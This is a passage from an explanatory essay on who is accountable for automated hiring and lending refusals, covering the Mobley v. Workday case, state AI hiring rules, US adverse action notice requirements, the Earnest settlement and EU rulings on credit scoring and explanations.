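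The standard for this ruling was low, and its only direct effect was that other applicants would be told about the case and could join it. According to Sellers, Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the period. That figure presumably includes rejections by recruiters who clicked a button, as Tom does, so it is not a count of rejections by AI.

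#### The June 2026 ruling

On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California law. Workday had argued that the state's rules didn't protect people outside California applying for jobs outside the state. She held that the rules could apply because the company had allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software penalizes disabled people by treating things such as employment gaps as warning signs. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

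Workday denied wrongdoing and said its technology looks "only at job qualifications". In July the judge refused to let the company appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

After the June ruling, ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that a class action would be heard in court, but the judge had not yet certified a class.

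#### Workday's November 2026 filings

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse class certification and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It called itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. The three features at issue came from two companies, and each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit.

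Mobley's side argued in 2025 that the applicants had all faced the same obstacle, an AI system that put older people at a disadvantage. Judge Lin accepted at that stage that it didn't matter if employers used the recommendations differently, because whether the system disadvantaged older people was the same question for everyone. The applicants now need evidence for this. On March 9, 2027, Judge Lin is due to hear their motion for class certification and Workday's motion to break up the age collective. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

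One of Workday's arguments is that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison could reveal only a large effect on how often people are rejected, because nearly every application fails anyway. If an unfair tool halved an older applicant's chance of an interview from 2% to 1%, she would get 99 rejections per 100 applications instead of 98, and she could hardly tell the two kinds of employer apart.

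Workday also points out that the applicants' expert didn't analyze age, because the data the parties exchanged doesn't include it. This is a serious gap in an age discrimination case. It also shows how dividing the work between employers and vendors can hide unequal treatment, since a vendor can score millions of people without having the data needed to check for it.

Workday's defense depends partly on recruiters owning their decisions. The recruiters who told Surati and colleagues that they were the deciding factor described their work much as Workday does. The experience of the recruiter who could move her agent's picks forward "almost blindly" is closer to the applicants' account, in which the employer has delegated part of the job. These recruiters used other tools and have no connection to the case. But if agency does have to be judged job by job, a court would need to know what recruiters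 did with a "low" rating, not just whether they believed they were in control.

### What state and city rules require

A ruling against Workday wouldn't necessarily relieve its customers of liability. A lawyer quoted by Sellers said the EEOC had made clear that employers are responsible for outside vendors' mistakes. State and city rules differ in how much they also require of vendors.

| Rule | Employer | Vendor |
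|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023 | Must have the tool audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates | No duties |
| Colorado's AI Act, as scheduled for June 2026 | Must assess the tool's impact and report discriminatory outcomes to the attorney general within 90 days | Parallel duties |
| Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026 | Can't use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim | Not covered by this provision |

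New York City's law carries penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But the employer needs the vendor's help to audit the tool, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors can refuse by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi also cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted an audit. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers them.

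An audit can also mislead because the city's guidance allows a vendor to combine data from several employers. The pymetrics study found that combined figures can hide disparities in individual positions, so an employer could publish a reassuring audit of a tool that disadvantages Black applicants for that employer's jobs.

Connecticut's provision most directly prevents a company from using its software as an excuse in court, and Mills calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. But it applies to the employer and doesn't require the recruiter to have reviewed anything. An employer might respond by giving its recruiters more time and authority to check rejections, or by having them click a box to confirm that they did.

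Disparate impact has lost support at the federal level. A 2025 executive order put the whole theory under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's effect on employment policy unclear. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can sue without the government, but their lawsuits rely on the theory.

### Contracts and indemnity

Employers and vendors can also divide the cost of a lawsuit by contract, for example with an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other. An indemnity can change who ends up paying without changing whom an applicant can sue.

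Suppose Tom's employer pays $900,000 to settle a discrimination claim over its screening tool (again, the numbers are invented). The vendor has promised to cover losses caused by its product, up to the previous year's fees of $60,000, so the employer still pays $840,000. If the contract also excludes losses caused by the customer's settings, the vendor may pay nothing, because the employer chose to hide candidates rated "low". The two companies would then have to argue over which part of the system caused the rejection, a question nobody could answer in Rosa's case.

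Contract terms are mostly private, so it's hard to say how common such limits are. Public advice suggests that employers can't assume they are protected. After the May 2025 ruling, the law firm Fisher Phillips told employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to "require contractual assurances" on nondiscrimination and data transparency (Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*). Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that contracts also specify who must correct biased training data and bad settings, how quickly, and at whose expense.

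In *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025) similarly call for a "chain of responsibility" that includes everyone involved. A good contract could create such a chain between companies, but it would do little for the recruiter, who probably hasn't read it, and even less for Rosa. Even if the vendor reimbursed Tom's employer in full, Tom would still have no explanation to give Rosa.

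### Recruiters who can't explain a score

There is reasonable evidence that many recruiters can't explain the scores they use. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 8% of recruiters had no idea what their algorithms prioritized, and others may have been overconfident. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that vendors often give employers only high-level summaries, in which case recruiters can't know much more. Recruiters can also struggle to explain rules that no vendor keeps secret. Tom couldn't explain why his old posting required two years' experience, although this was his own employer's rule, written in plain English.

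Evidence that opacity makes recruiters feel less responsible is much weaker. The closest example comes from banking, where newly promoted consultants at Main Finance couldn't explain the software's refusals and were glad to stay out of the argument. But they also had no power to change the decision, which alone could explain their relief. Recruiters, by contrast, can often still open an application when they don't understand its "low" rating.

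Some recruiters felt responsible without understanding the tool. Jessie felt that a bad candidate reflected on her, but she didn't know why the software kept proposing unsuitable people. Recruiters in several of the studies that Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed complained about opaque systems and the loss of contextual judgment. This suggests that they considered the decisions theirs, since they would otherwise have had less reason to complain, although they may just have found the tools annoying.

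An explanation doesn't necessarily make people act more independently, either. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment could see the reasons for each grade and still followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. The experiment didn't measure whether seeing the reasons made them feel more responsible. To isolate the effect of hiding the reasons, researchers would have to give two groups of recruiters the same ratings and the same power to overrule them, but show the reasons to only one group.

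Opacity may matter most before a recruiter feels any responsibility, because she has to suspect a mistake before she can feel responsible for correcting it. If Tom looked through the candidates hidden from his list, he would see the same "low" beside Rosa's name as beside the name of someone who had never worked in an office. If the screen instead read "no payroll experience found", he could check her résumé and see within seconds that this was wrong.

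## Whether a duty to give reasons makes lenders and employers own the decision

Tom's screen showed Rosa as a "low" match for the payroll job, and nobody had to tell her even that. A US bank that refused her a loan would have had to give her its main reasons, at least if she asked. A duty like this might make staff understand a refusal well enough to defend it. But software can also write the reasons, so the lender can meet this duty without any employee knowing why it refused the applicant.

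### What US lenders must tell people they refuse

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out its detailed rules. Once a lender has a complete application, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, its adverse action notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains.

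Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a refusal just by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. So when Helen's bank refuses Luis his car loan, it can't simply write that he scored 636 and needed 640.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers information from credit bureaus and similar companies. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender has to name the bureau and tell Luis that he can get a free copy of the report. It also has to disclose any credit score it used, with the key factors that lowered it. These rights depend on where the information came from. For a borrower refused over her rental history, they vary with how the lender obtained the record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

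The FCRA notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and can't provide the specific reasons for it. In effect, US law makes the lender acknowledge in writing that the refusal was its own decision, no matter how heavily it relied on the bureau's score.

The lender also can't rely on the credit bureau's explanation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, that listing the factors that lowered someone's credit score doesn't satisfy the separate duty to explain the refusal. Luis may therefore get two lists, one about his credit score and one about the bank's decision.

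### How a scorecard produces reasons

Suppose Luis's 636 came from the bank's own scorecard, which adds up points for six factors (the numbers are invented). To find the reasons, the bank has to compare his points on each factor with a standard. The commentary accepts two standards, the average for applicants who only just passed and the average for all applicants, as well as any other method with substantially similar results.

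| Factor | Luis | Just passed | Difference | All applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 150 | 140 | +10 | 165 | −15 |
| Share of card limits in use | 90 | 115 | −25 | 125 | −35 |
| Time in current job | 60 | 75 | −15 | 80 | −20 |
| Length of credit history | 96 | 100 | −4 | 125 | −29 |
| Recent applications for credit | 110 | 105 | +5 | 105 | +5 |
| Bank account history | 130 | 110 | +20 | 110 | +20 |
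| Total | 636 | 645 | −9 | 710 | −74 |

The software drops the factors on which Luis did better than the standard and ranks the rest by how far he fell short. Each factor has a reason code, which the software turns into a stock phrase. Under the first method, the notice would list "proportion of card balances to limits", "length of employment" and "length of credit history", in that order.

Under the second method, length of credit history moves up to second place and late payments appear as a fourth reason. Luis had a better record on late payments than people the bank approved, so he might well spend a year worrying about the wrong thing. Regulation B permits both methods. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but states that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

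The bank can produce either list without anyone opening Luis's file. Whoever chose the method, perhaps years ago, decided what explanation he would get, and Helen may not see the reasons until Luis does.

The reasons can still help him. His card balances lowered his score the most, and he was only four points short. If Helen knows a card payment will reach his file within a week, she can tell him to apply again.

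But the lender doesn't have to justify the decision in the notice. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's stay was too short or why that matters. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if its connection to repayment isn't clear. Luis's signed contract for a better job isn't on the scorecard, so it can't appear among the reasons. Helen could read him the whole list accurately and still be unable to say why the bank should have refused him.

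### When a person has to supply the reason

The commentary ties the reasons to whichever part of the process refused the applicant.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the scoring stage | Factors in the score |
| One fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal | That fact |
| The applicant passed the score but staff refused | Factors that staff reviewed |
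| The score was inconclusive and staff refused | Both the score and the staff review |

In the last two rows, the duty to give reasons comes closest to making someone own a refusal. If Helen rejects an applicant who passed the scorecard, the bank can't cite the scorecard's reasons, even where she and the scorecard considered the same facts. It has to give reasons that relate to what she reviewed. She may still choose a vague phrase, but the notice at least describes a person's judgment.

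Most of the pressure therefore falls on staff who depart from the score to refuse someone. Suppose Helen could have overridden Luis's score but decided not to. The notice would probably list the same three factors as before, because he failed at the scoring stage, and it would not mention her decision.

### The federal guidance on complex algorithms

A lender can easily see how much each factor in a six-factor scorecard affected an applicant's score. In a model that combines hundreds of variables, the effect of one can depend on the values of the others, so the lender needs a more complicated method to decide which ones mattered most.

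The CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that an algorithm's complexity didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. In September 2023, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders couldn't just pick the closest reason from the checklist in Regulation B's sample notices if the reasons listed there were inaccurate or too general.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars only interpreted the law. ECOA still requires lenders to give reasons, and the official commentary still requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender with a complex model has much the same duty as in 2024, but there is less indication that the CFPB will pursue it for a poor explanation.

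The agency has also cut back other parts of Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued the agency on October 29, 2026 for eliminating or narrowing three protections against discrimination. Some federal supervision continues. In November, according to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting could serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. But the most detailed recent account of problems with the reasons given for decisions comes from a state.

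### Earnest's drop-down menu

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its underwriting, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit breaking the law, so the account below is the state's version.

The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how employees refused applicants by hand. They chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked reasons that Earnest's models used, such as the rank of an applicant's school or the type of degree. If the true reason wasn't there, the employee picked another one.

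Earnest later introduced a model to write the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the software had refused the application, without knowing how the model had reached its result.

This employee has the file and has to produce an explanation, but she is a weaker safeguard than the law might be expected to create. The decision has already been made, and she can't see the basis for it. Because the applicant is waiting for a letter, she can only guess at the reason. Her guess may sound more convincing than "your score was too low" but be less accurate.

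Earnest's human judgments caused problems too. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override it on approvals and interest rates. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them. For instance, an underwriter could offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and Earnest had no regular practice for recording exceptions. Internal messages show underwriters unsure what to decide and discussing their own biases.

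These underwriters had control, and some evidently worried about how colleagues used it. Worrying about this is a way of feeling responsible, but without a record of the exceptions they made, they would have struggled to answer for any particular one later.

Other rules left no room for judgment. Until June 2023 Earnest automatically refused applicants who didn't have at least a green card, before they had submitted a full application. Until September 2017 one of its models also used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the state says penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. A notice could have disclosed either factor accurately, and the state would still have objected to its use.

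The state also alleges that Earnest built a later model partly to reproduce the decisions in its earlier loan program. If so, when an employee was asked to explain a refusal by the later model, the reason might have been a habit of her former colleagues.

The settlement requires Earnest to keep a record of each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used that prediction. Earnest must also set up an oversight team and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions. These terms help staff more than a longer drop-down menu would. The settlement doesn't give the number of notices that were wrong, and no one seems to have asked the employees whether they considered the refusals their own decisions.

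### When the score itself is the decision

In the US, the notice sent to a rejected applicant states that the credit bureau didn't make the decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, came close to the opposite position in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), better known as the SCHUFA case.

A woman was refused a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA about the data and logic behind the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scores worked but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information to companies that made their own decisions.

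The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the bank alone made the decision, the rule wouldn't cover SCHUFA's calculation of the score. The woman could ask the bank to explain, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't owe her an explanation.

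The court closed this gap by treating calculating the score as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording Michalsons quotes. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came from the independent decisions of whoever used the score.

So whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on how someone else uses its score. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the court left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role in this case and whether national law contained a valid exception.

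Suppose two German banks buy the same SCHUFA score for the same applicant. The first refuses everyone below a threshold. At the second, an analyst considers the score along with the rest of the file and refuses. SCHUFA may have made an automated decision in the first case but probably not in the second, though it did the same thing for both banks. A bank that wants to keep SCHUFA outside the rule on automated decisions therefore has a reason to employ an analyst, and almost as good a reason to describe its process as if it employed one.

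The first bank remains fully responsible under the judgment, because its threshold turned the score into a refusal and it still chose not to lend. But the judgment means that the company with the knowledge to explain can also have a duty to do so, which is more than the US rules require of a credit bureau.

### What counts as an explanation in the EU

A second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) of February 2025, concerned how much an applicant must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

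The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Luis would then be told that four more points for his card balances would have got him the loan. This is more helpful than "proportion of card balances to limits", and a computer can calculate it just as easily. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

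Better explanations for applicants don't necessarily help staff, who often get less explanation than the court would require for applicants. HIIG recommends that banks explain the logic and limits of their automated systems to everyone from counter staff to risk analysts.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further than either judgment because it brings a person into the process. Its rules have been due to apply in member states since November 20, 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view and a review of the decision. If the reviewer has real authority, Luis could show her his employment contract and she would have to take it into account. The rules are only weeks old, so it's too early to know how lenders will staff these reviews.

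Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to explanation that covers credit scoring and recruitment. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organization that used the AI to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter choose from the AI's ranked list.

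Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Article 86 relies on those rules to identify which systems are high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before then.

Employers may also struggle to comply if, as Punzi and colleagues describe, the vendor built its tool on another company's language model and can't get the technical details itself.

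### Rejected job applicants and the Eightfold lawsuit

In the US, no general federal law gives a rejected job applicant the right to a reason. Tom can send the same rejection email to 590 people without mentioning payroll experience or match scores. An employer may have to justify a rejection if the applicant sues, but most applicants never sue, and few know enough to tell whether they should.

The main exception involves background checks. The FCRA's notice duty covers anyone who acts on a consumer report, including employers (adverse action circular, Federal Register, 2024). An employer that wants to reject someone because of such a report must first give her a copy, and she can then correct errors such as another person's conviction.

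In January 2026 two job applicants sued the software company Eightfold AI in California, arguing that the same law covers hiring scores. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant's fit with the job. This, they say, makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency and its scores consumer reports. Eightfold disputes the claims and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

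The CFPB took a similar view in a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for hiring but withdrew the circular in May 2025, so applicants have to rely on the statute itself.

If this theory had applied to Rosa, she could have seen her report before the employer rejected her, noticed the missing certificate, and disputed the error. The employer still wouldn't have had to give her its reasons, because the FCRA gives people access to a report's contents but doesn't require the report's user to explain its decision.

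Oddly, the theory would also require the employer to tell Rosa that the scoring company did not make the decision, even if nobody at the employer had looked at her application. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, applicants are trying to hold a vendor liable for discrimination because it took part in the decision. The Eightfold applicants want to treat the vendor as the supplier of a report, which would give them better information but leave the employer as the official decision-maker.

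### New duties in California and Colorado

In two states, rules that take effect on January 1, 2027 give some rejected applicants more. Colorado's law, signed in May 2026, repealed a broader AI act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The table draws on the text of Colorado's law (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*) and on a comparison in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

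| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| What the person can learn | How the tool processed her data, what it produced and how the business used that | What role the tool played and, on request, its name, its developer and the kinds of data it used |
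| What she can ask for | An alternative process or a human appeal, with exceptions that include some hiring tools | Correction of factual errors, and human review where commercially reasonable |

California and Colorado treat a recruiter's involvement differently. California's rules don't cover a tool if someone knows how to interpret its output, analyzes that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer there can therefore avoid the duty to explain by having its recruiters make real decisions. In Colorado, the employer may still have to explain the tool's part even when a person makes the decision.

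Colorado's rules are unusually detailed about the human decision-maker's role. The state's attorney general adopted them on November 19, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). If an employer reviews a score or ranking before or during a decision, the rules presume that the score or ranking influenced the outcome. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

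A decision that went against the tool's output can also count as evidence. This is sensible, but an employer could abuse it by telling recruiters to disagree with the software occasionally.

Business groups object to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption and give companies at least twelve months to comply.

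The human review is the part most likely to affect ownership. Under the Colorado law, the reviewer must consider the primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must be able to approve, modify or override the decision. Staney adds that the employer has 45 days to finish the review and that AI may not assist with it. A reviewer who met these conditions would probably spot Rosa's missing certificate, and would have to decide for herself whether "wages administration" counts as payroll experience.

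But this happens only if Rosa asks. Suppose 600 rejected applicants for one job have the right to a review, 5% of them request it and each review takes 15 minutes. The employer would spend seven and a half hours properly considering 30 people, and would consider the other 570 no more carefully than before. It might also refuse some requests, since the law requires review only where commercially reasonable. The adopted rules spell out when companies can decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

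Lenders may notice less of a change because they don't have to send a separate Colorado notice if their federal notice also meets the state's requirements. To meet them, a lender may need to add a statement about the tool's role to the federal notice.

Staney reports that Colorado's rules aren't yet final and that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so Rosa couldn't use it to sue.

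### Whether giving reasons changes how staff decide

None of the interviews, experiments or lending records discussed so far compares staff who must give applicants reasons with similar staff who don't have to. A duty to explain could plausibly make people own their decisions, but this is therefore untested, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The student experiment by Kupfer and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a duty to give reasons. Telling participants they would have to explain their choices did little to make them check more. But expecting a researcher's questions is different from writing to a rejected job applicant.

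The Swiss banks provide some evidence in favor, since the overrides for which loan officers had to file a reason helped predict which financially weak clients would repay. But the officers gave these reasons to colleagues rather than clients, and the overrides were upgrades, not refusals.

The Swiss officers also had to find a reason before their decision took effect. At Earnest, employees allegedly looked for one after the model had refused the applicant. The timing probably matters a great deal, because someone who can't think of a good reason beforehand can still change her mind, but afterward she can only improve the wording of her explanation.

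Authority to change the decision also matters. Helen already understood why the bank had refused Luis and disagreed with the refusal. Making her write the reasons in her own words would have improved the letter to Luis without changing the result. The experienced consultants at Main Finance were in a worse position, since they couldn't change refusals and didn't know the rules behind them.

A lender could test the claim fairly easily. It could let all its loan officers reverse refusals, but require a random half of them to explain each refusal in a sentence before seeing the software's reason codes. If the duty works as its supporters hope, officers in that half should reverse more bad refusals and be better able to explain the refusals they let stand when a customer calls.

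An officer who has just written a justification may instead become attached to it and defend a refusal she would otherwise have questioned. She would feel more responsible for the decision, but the applicant would be no better off.
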